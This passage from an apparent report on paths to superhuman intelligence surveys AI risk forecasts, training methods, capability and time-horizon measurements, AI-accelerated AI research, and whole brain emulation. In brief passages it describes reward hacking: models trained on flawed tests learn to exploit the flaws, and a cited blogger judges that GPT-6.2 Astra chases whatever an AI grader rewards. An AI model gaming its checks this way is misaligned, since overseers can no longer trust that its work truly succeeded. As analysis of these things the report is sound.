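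The definition of a disaster makes an even bigger difference. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 some AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, an MIT study, 272 experts judged that each of 18 kinds of AI risk had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, defined as a million deaths or a $100 billion loss. The panel set its threshold for a catastrophe at over 800 million deaths and put the chance of one by 2030 at 1%, even under rapid progress.

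Small changes of wording seem to matter less when the question is about the same outcome. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, four versions of its extinction question in 2023 produced medians of 5%, 5%, 5% and 10%. Wording affects answers about timing much more. In the 2024 round, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 56 years earlier than the date for the automation of every occupation, although the two milestones sound almost equivalent.

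Readers can also mistake what a survey measured. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, then corrected the report after a critic objected, as recorded in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. Experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the best match. Someone who multiplied the 10% risk of catastrophe by 23% would therefore be treating a predicted share of the panel as a probability.

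### Could debate or experience settle it?

Forecasters normally improve by finding out that they were wrong, which they can't do with extinction. Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting events that happen often enough for their forecasts to be scored. Telling a 0.4% risk from a 3% one would take hundreds of comparable cases, since a hundred cases would produce only about three disasters even at the higher rate. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

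Some of the tournament's short-range predictions can already be checked. Its superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and its AI specialists expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. On the questions that had resolved when the Forecasting Research Institute checked, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the more accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction. Both groups underestimated AI progress. That is a reason to raise estimates that are low because they assume AI will stay weak, but it is little evidence of what a very capable AI would do.

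Four months of debate in the tournament did not close the gap between the two sides either. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues then recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly and had them spend weeks looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much. The answer to one of the best test questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point.

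The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon AI could do such damage and whether society would have time to adapt, which is also where Narayanan and Kapoor differ from their critics. Both groups' answers give some support to the impact claim, because such damage on a large enough scale would count as a very large impact.

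### Brain emulation and the other routes

All these numbers are about AI. None of the surveys covered how dangerous or beneficial smarter-than-human intelligence would be if it came from emulated brains, enhanced children, implants or better-organised groups.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) analyze brain emulation qualitatively in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* and argue that its risk depends mainly on the order in which the necessary technologies arrive. If researchers completed the first emulation when the largest computer could run it at only a tenth of human speed, society would have years to get used to emulations. If they completed it after computers had become 10,000 times more powerful, the largest one could run a thousand emulations at full human speed on the first day. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, while computers are slower.

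They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Scans of many different people could then already exist when someone first got emulation to work, so there would be more emulations at the start and copies of one person would be less likely to dominate.

The risk from emulation also depends on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computers' processing time. If thieves can easily take it to run emulations, Eckersley and Sandberg think the technology would be more likely to destabilise international politics. They tentatively favour publishing the methods and software openly, which would make emulation safer if computers are secure but possibly more dangerous if they aren't.

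Eckersley and Sandberg don't turn this into a probability of catastrophe. Surveys can therefore help estimate AI's impact in the sum over routes from the start of this report, but for the other four routes we still have to estimate impact by judging what each technology could do.

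## How would AI surpass human intelligence, and how close is it?

AI is the easiest of the five routes to judge, because companies already sell the technology and outside groups test the important new versions. In November 2026 an AI system helped prove a theorem that mathematicians had sought for more than 160 years. That month, OpenAI reported that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, still failed at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Much of this contrast comes from how developers train these systems.

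### How developers make AI more capable

Every leading AI system is built around a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, the model takes part of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is" and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 20%. The training program calculates a penalty of −ln(0.20), or about 1.61. It then works out how a slight change in each parameter would affect the penalty, and adjusts them all slightly to lower it. If the probability of "Canberra" rises to 25%, the penalty falls to about 1.39.

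After training on trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, a huge number of facts and some ability to reason, because it's hard to predict the next line of a calculation without doing the calculation. It may contain more knowledge than any single author of the text has. But training a model only to imitate people is unlikely to make it better than the best of them.

Reinforcement learning can take a model further. The developer sets a problem with a checkable answer, such as writing a program that has to pass certain tests, and the model tries it, say, 16 times. Each attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If four pass, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. The training program makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the failures less likely, in proportion to those differences. Nobody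 needs to know how to solve the problem, as long as a computer can check a solution, so the model can surpass the people whose work it learned from. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself, then won 100 games to 0 against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, so the problems have to be ones it can sometimes solve. If the tests are flawed, it learns to exploit the flaws. Many important tasks have no quick test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to confirm.

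Models also do better when they use more computation to answer. They can write pages of working first, or try many approaches. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. Someone or something still has to pick out a successful attempt. A computer can do that for mathematical proofs, but at the same success rate, 50 business plans would include about five good ones, with no fast way to tell which.

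AI systems now do some of the work of building their successors, such as writing code and monitoring training runs. This will make progress accelerate only if each improvement speeds up the work enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of the next. Companies also keep buying more computing power. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

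### What software can do that brains can't

Bostrom's claim that digital components are about ten million times faster than neurons is about right, but it compares a chip's clock rate with a neuron's firing rate, which doesn't measure how fast a computer or a brain thinks. A large model needs hundreds of billions of arithmetic operations to produce one token, and a brain's neurons all work at the same time.

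A better estimate of speed starts from what a model has to do for each token. To produce one token from a model with 100 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, a chip has to read all 100 gigabytes from memory. At four terabytes a second this takes 25 milliseconds, so the model writes 40 tokens a second, or about 30 words. People speak at about 2.5 words a second, so the model is about 12 times as fast, and engineers can make it several times faster by spreading it over more chips. This is still a rough guide, because a model may need pages of working for something a person sees at a glance.

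Copying is probably a bigger advantage than speed. It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a scientist, but copying a 100-gigabyte model over a fast connection takes 80 seconds. The computers that trained the model can then run a great many copies of it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, and running the finished model takes two. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so computers that did that much training could then generate up to 45 trillion tokens in the same amount of time. If training took 90 days, that is as many words as five million people would speak in 90 days, talking eight hours a day. Real systems generate text less efficiently than this, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they are less useful than the same number of people with different ideas.

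Copies of an AI model can pool what they learn. During training, thousands of chips work on different examples and combine the results into one set of parameters, as if every surgeon in a country woke each morning with all the others' experience. But most models stop learning this way once they are released. A copy that spends a week working out how a firm keeps its accounts can usually share what it learned only through written notes.

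Developers can also edit a model, test the new version against the old one, and undo the change if it did harm, which nobody can do with a living brain. But they still understand little about what particular parameters do, so they mostly improve models through more training rather than by editing parameters directly.

Hardware can grow as well. A brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, whereas a data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much electricity as 50 million brains. The comparison also shows how wasteful computers are, but a company can make up for the waste as long as it can pay for the power.

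### What the best systems can do

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading AI tests often stop being useful within two years because the best models score close to the maximum, and that test questions leak into training data.

The best AI score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, rose from about 5% at its release in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the higher score and later solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch had corrected the problems in between, so the two scores are not for exactly the same test, but corrections can't explain a rise of that size.

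ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something new, using small video games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, while the best AI score in March 2026 was 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around it, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. The lower score is the fair one for comparing models from different companies, but the higher one also matters for judging what AI can do, since companies sell models together with such software.

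The most impressive result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed that was perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in pure mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026, having developed it with an internal version of Claude. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it came with about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof of the classical hypothesis. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*.

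According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the direction, starting with a simpler setting and then moving to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He has said that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end and often "outpaced" him. The result is strong evidence that AI can help to produce new ideas of the highest quality, at least in a field where a computer can check every line. It doesn't show that AI could have chosen the approach without an expert. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard has also noted that no human fully understands the proof yet.

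### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of progress on practical work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which it predicts that an AI agent will succeed half the time. To calculate it, METR times people on a set of software tasks and runs each model about eight times on every task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR then fits a curve that can be written as:

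p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80% horizon was about 4 hours, which fits the curve if k = 1. On the same curve, the model would succeed 98% of the time only on tasks of about 20 minutes or less. A model with a long time horizon can therefore still fail often on short tasks.

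METR warned in May that its tasks could not give reliable estimates above 16 hours. If the longest tasks in a test take eight hours and k = 1, a model with a 30-hour horizon should solve 79% of those tasks, and one with a 100-hour horizon 93%. With only ten tasks of that length, the two models' results should differ by just one or two successes. Adding longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

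In November METR published new results that include much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a report in The Information, summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR estimated how long people would need for the added tasks, so the new horizons depend partly on those estimates.

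In the same update, METR tested the models' judgment. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### What happens in real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI made these estimates itself, and success rates varied widely between kinds of work. The table adds two figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article about the same data.

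| Task at OpenAI | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

We can roughly convert OpenAI's averages into time horizons. If we treat the two groups of tasks as lasting three and six hours and use METR's kind of curve, the October figures imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes. The technologist Ramez Naam gets a similar result in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the 80% horizon for real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

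Part of the gap arises because METR bases its times on skilled programmers who are usually new to the particular problem. An expert who knows the problem well might be up to ten times faster. That could explain most of the gap between a working week and two hours at 50% success, but not the gap Naam finds at 80%. Real work also depends on things a test leaves out, such as what a team tried last month and what a colleague meant by a vague request. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. He may be right, but researchers tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

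Tests outside OpenAI also show that AI falls short in real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do in their jobs. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even the two that score highest on its capabilities index. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He also thinks it pursues whatever an AI grader would reward, as one would expect if reinforcement learning had taught it to satisfy imperfect checkers.

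Open-ended research is harder still. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The weakness was in the part of the job that is hardest to check automatically. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and newer models have come out since.

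People also step in more often than headline success rates suggest. In September, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI counted as successes had needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). AI that needs this much help can save researchers a lot of time, but it can't yet replace them.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

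The companies' own figures suggest rapid change. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. In informal polls, its staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered their answers very weak evidence.

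OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Yet the researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. One said that an agent had suggested important ideas. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released after rating it "High" for AI self-improvement.

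Until November, the public had little reason to think that the pace of progress had doubled. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, though a private version gave this estimate with less confidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one figure in the private version.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, is the best outside evidence so far. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused this, and tentatively attributed about 80%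 of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

A doubling of the company's pace and a twelvefold gain in personal productivity could both be correct. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would take about half as long. But the estimate of a doubling is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The index also mostly covers tasks with clear answers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) cites METR's warning that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

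Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders can't check how METR separated the effect of AI from other causes. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Even if METR is right, a doubling does not prove that there is a self-sustaining loop, because Anthropic's staff and computing power also changed during that year. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next 12 months, but was not confident about this.

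### Will present methods be enough?

Some prominent researchers think language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however much companies spend on them. Yann LeCun calls them "not a viable path" to it, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He thinks that a mind needs an internal model of how the physical world behaves, and that text alone is a poor way to acquire one.

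One of LeCun's arguments is that errors accumulate. If each token has a small chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is only 37%. The Riemann proof is strong evidence that models can recover. It runs to millions of lines, so even a tiny error rate would have made success almost impossible if Claude couldn't find and repair its mistakes. But Lean detects mistakes in a proof, and most jobs have no equivalent, so LeCun's argument still has force for long tasks without a checker.

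Language models also learn inefficiently. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Llama 3 trained on roughly 100,000 times as many. This inefficiency matters less for software than it would for people, because a model can be trained once and then copied. But it could still hold AI back in fields where data is scarce or where each employer does things differently.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable in situations unlike their training data, and that developers should combine them with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. In September he disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026). The results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken his argument about unfamiliar situations, since the games were designed to be new to the player. His case for explicit rules is stronger, because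 Lean is that kind of program. But combining language models with such programs has turned out to be fairly easy, so the systems that companies build around the models need not share their limits.

The recent pace of progress may not last. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that progress sped up because reinforcement learning started as a tiny share of spending on computation. A developer that spends 1% of its computation on reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold without adding much to the total. Once the share reaches 50%, another tenfold increase requires a much bigger budget. The post predicted that time horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's results did not show this slowdown by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year.

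The strongest reason for doubt is that the fastest progress has come where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to other work. AI may therefore become superhuman at proofs and code years before it can run a laboratory or judge which question is worth a decade of work. The length of the delay depends on whether developers can find good training signals for judgment, or whether skill at checkable tasks carries over without them. The 2026 evidence shows that some skill does carry over, since the agents' success on OpenAI's messy research tasks roughly doubled in seven months.

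Even if LeCun is right about language models, AI could still be the first route to smarter-than-human intelligence. He has co-founded a company to build a different kind of AI, one that learns from video and other sensory data.

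## Could a copied human brain get there first?

AI developers have to find a design that produces intelligence. Whole brain emulation would avoid that problem by copying the human brain, which already works. Engineers would need to know how each part of a brain behaves, but not why billions of those parts together produce intelligence. The idea appeals particularly to people who think present AI methods lack something important.

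*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out a technical roadmap, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the progress since then. Both distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs. A language model trained on a woman's diary is a simulation of her. It may write like her, but if someone asks about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make up an answer. An emulation would reproduce the processes in her brain that led her to write the diary, so it would either recall the memory or report that it was gone.

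To emulate a brain, researchers scan it, turn the scan into a model of how its neurons behave, and run the model on a computer connected to a real or virtual body.

### Scanning the brain

A human brain has 86 billion neurons and well over 100 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Ordinary light microscopes can't show anything smaller than about 200 nanometres, and many of the structures that matter are 10 or 20 times smaller. To follow every fibre and tell neighbouring synapses apart, a scan needs a resolution of around 15 nanometres.

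Researchers scan brain tissue in cubes about 10 nanometres across. A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ of these cubes, and a human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. At one byte per cube, a scan of the whole brain would fill more than a billion one-terabyte hard drives.

The standard method for mapping a brain is to preserve it chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. The process destroys the brain, and no known method can scan a living one in comparable detail.

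A 2023 Wellcome Trust report, cited in Max Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), estimated that imaging a mouse brain would take twenty microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. A human brain has roughly 2,400 times the volume, so imaging one with the same equipment would take about 240,000 microscope-years. Checking the software's work would cost far more than the imaging, at $7 billion to $21 billion for the mouse. One mouse neuron can take 40 hours to check, and at that rate all 70 million would take about 1.4 million years of full-time work.

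Newer techniques have greatly lowered these estimates. Expansion microscopy uses a gel like the one in nappies to swell the tissue to as much as twenty times its normal size, so that cheaper light microscopes can see the wiring. Protein "barcodes" give each neuron its own colour. Google's PATHFINDER program cuts human checking about 80-fold. Schons thinks these advances could bring a mouse connectome down to about five years and $100 million. But an 80-fold cut would still leave 17,500 years of checking for a mouse, and a person has about 1,200 times as many neurons. A human connectome is practical only if software does almost all the checking, which many experts expect it to do soon.

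Schons's extrapolation puts the first human connectome at about $100 billion at current equipment prices. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo posted on LessWrong, estimates about $4 billion, assuming engineers combine the best expansion chemistry with much faster microscopes. The memo presents its figures, which were worked out with help from Claude, as rough. Both estimates are small compared with the $725 billion that four technology companies planned to invest in 2026, so cost would not prevent a scan if someone wanted one badly enough.

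### From a wiring map to a working brain

A connectome records which neurons connect and how many synapses link them. It leaves out how much current each synapse passes, how long a signal takes to cross and how readily each neuron fires, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. Modellers have to guess these values or adjust them until the model matches recordings from living brains.

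Good recordings of brain activity are scarce. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method has yet captured every signal from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal. Sampling a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, about the current limit, yields 20 million measurements a second. Sampling every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would yield about 17 trillion, nearly a million times as many.

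Sceptics often point to the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, yet nobody has faithfully emulated the worm. Schons blames the difficulty of recording from an animal that twists and swings its head as it crawls. Even in worms held still, the best recordings cover only about half the neurons. Computing power can't be the reason, since a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. The difficulty of recording explains the worm's case fairly well, but it is also a problem in people, whose neurons mostly lie too deep for any microscope to observe. For large brains, Schons expects researchers to infer how neurons behave from the structure and molecules of dead tissue, an approach he calls speculative.

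Learning is probably the hardest part to copy. A signal crosses a synapse in milliseconds, but synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and new ones form over days and weeks. A detailed scan destroys the tissue, so nobody can scan the same synapse before and after learning changes it. How synapses change also depends on hormones, sleep and proteins that most scans don't record.

Most current models therefore keep their synapses fixed. A human emulation built that way might behave normally for a few minutes, but it could not remember a conversation afterwards, so it would be useless as a scientist. The LessWrong memo argues that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might seem fine at first and then drift away from the original person, much as long-term use of a drug can change someone's personality.

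### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

The table gives the state of the art for four species, based on Schons and on Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most advanced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete | Reproduces some specific behaviours |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Reproduces feeding and grooming responses |
| Mouse | 70 million | Small pieces only | About 50,000 neurons of the visual cortex |
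| Human | 86 billion | Small pieces only | All the neurons, much simplified, with mostly guessed wiring |

The fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley published in 2024 is surprisingly simple. Every neuron has the same electrical properties, and the strength of each connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant, which the researchers found by trial and error. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, in roughly the pattern seen in real flies. But they had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere, and the model could not fly, learn or court a mate.

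In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems made a much bolder claim. It announced "We've uploaded a fruit fly" and released a video in which a brain model controlled a virtual fly's body. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique of the announcement, points to Eon's own technical notes, which acknowledged that the visual system in the video was "somewhat decorative" and that staff had chosen some of the links between brain and body by hand. Eon had connected existing models of a fly's brain and body into a working loop, which is useful engineering but well short of copying a fly.

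Two weeks after the announcement, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team posted a test of such demonstrations. They attached a model of a worm's connectome to a virtual fly body, then trained the combination until it could control the body, according to The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. Worms have no legs or wings, so the skill must have come from the training, not the worm's wiring. Convincing movement in a virtual animal is therefore weak evidence that its connectome produces that movement.

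On 3 September 2026, researchers at the Janelia Research Campus and Google published the connectome of a male fly, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, as Gizmodo reported in *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain*. It is the first map of an insect's entire central nervous system, according to Virtual Fly Brain's *The first complete map of a male fly's entire central nervous system* (2026). The map includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which modellers need for a virtual brain to control a body through its own wiring.

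Within days, people posted videos of the fly's brain apparently playing *Doom*, *Minecraft* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The *Beat Saber* program had learned a single song and made little use of what the fly was supposed to see. In other projects, the programmers put a flexible, trained network on top of the connectome or trained the connectome itself, so almost any wiring might have worked as well.

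The wiring does reveal something about function, though. A model of the fly's visual system correctly predicts which neurons in living flies respond to which sights, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*. But flies are a favourable case. Mineault notes that their wiring varies little between flies and determines much of what they do, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. A human emulation would have to get learning right, and the fly models leave it out.

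### What would it cost to run?

In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips (GPUs), the kind AI companies use. The simulation ran at 1/120th of normal speed, so about five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The team was testing hardware rather than trying to copy anyone's mind. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of a team member's brain, although MRI is far too coarse to show single neurons, and gave each neuron an average of only 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

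Most of the delay came from moving data between chips. The LessWrong memo estimates that a more realistic emulation would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of every synapse in memory. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to $40,000 an hour. The emulation might run at up to five times human speed, so an hour of its thinking would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a highly paid human expert. By the memo's figures, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 emulations.

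Those prices are for today's chips, and no emulation is ready to run on them. If the cost of computing halved every two and a half years, the price of an hour of emulated thought would fall to $200 in 13 to 19 years. That would be between 2039 and 2045, before Schons expects the first human emulation. Running costs alone would therefore be a weak reason to dismiss emulation, but they are a stronger reason to doubt that it could compete with AI, which would benefit from the same cheaper chips and doesn't have to reproduce the parts of a brain that manage breathing and balance.

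### How would a copy become smarter than the original?

A perfect emulation would at first be only as clever as the person scanned. To become smarter, it would have to rely on the same advantages AI has as software (speed, copying and editing), and each is less certain for a copied brain.

How fast a copied brain can run depends on how quickly the computer's chips can exchange signals. The memo assumes that the computer updates every neuron each tenth of a millisecond of brain time. At five times human speed, it has 20 microseconds for each update, including the time for chips to exchange signals. At a thousand times human speed, it would have a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels 30 metres. Such a machine wouldn't violate the laws of physics, but it would have to be much more compact than a present-day data centre.

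Copying would be easier. A laboratory could run a hundred copies of its best chemist, each working on a different problem, and keep a backup made when she was rested and enthusiastic. The copies would share her blind spots but understand one another unusually well.

Engineers could edit the copy by adding neurons to a region or changing how quickly its synapses learn. According to the memo, this probably wouldn't go smoothly, because even small chemical changes to a brain can alter judgment and personality. The edited copy might also be a conscious person, so each failed edit could do serious harm.

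Hanson thinks the first two advantages would be enough to transform the world. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of emulations, or "ems", whose minds are little better than human ones. As in his growth model, labour would no longer be scarce, because a company could copy an em in minutes. Suppose an em costs $2 an hour to run and can earn $30. Its owner and every competitor would keep making copies until there were so many ems that the wage fell close to $2.

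Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand people, the ones who turn out to be most productive. They would live and work in virtual offices, typically at about a thousand times human speed. Ordinary people could no longer earn a living by working, though those who owned property or shares could become rich as the economy doubled every month or so. Hanson thinks this era might last a year or two, which would feel like a thousand years or more to a typical em.

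His account depends heavily on cheap hardware. If an emulation cost $40,000 an hour to run, there would be no reason to copy anyone. It also assumes that scanners can copy particular people along with their skills. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, which would make them generic. A generic brain might have to learn everything from infancy, and even at five times human speed it would need four years to reach the equivalent of age 20. Emulation could still have an enormous impact once it was cheap and could copy particular people, but the first successful emulation would probably be expensive and generic.

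### When could a human emulation arrive?

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he estimates that a convincing mouse emulation would follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. By his margins of error, the costs could be ten times higher and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, possibly until the end of the century.

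Even his central figure assumes further savings, since his extrapolation at current equipment costs came to about $100 billion for the connectome alone. In a guide to the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, he warns that all the evidence so far comes from organisms a few millimetres long, so any generalisation to larger brains is speculative. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

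Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, took a more formal approach. A Monte Carlo model runs the same calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, so that the spread of results reflects how uncertain the inputs are. In each of 100,000 runs, his program drew:

- the level of detail an emulation needs, centred on the electrical behaviour of individual neurons
- a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely
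- a future path for the price of computing, fitted to past data and eventually levelling off
- a year within the next 30 in which serious work on brain-scale scanning begins
- the time needed to perfect scanning, with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10
- the time needed to learn how to turn a scan into a model, with a standard deviation of 30 years

Emulation arrives when the last of the three requirements is ready:

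T = max(T for hardware, T for scanning, T for neuroscience)
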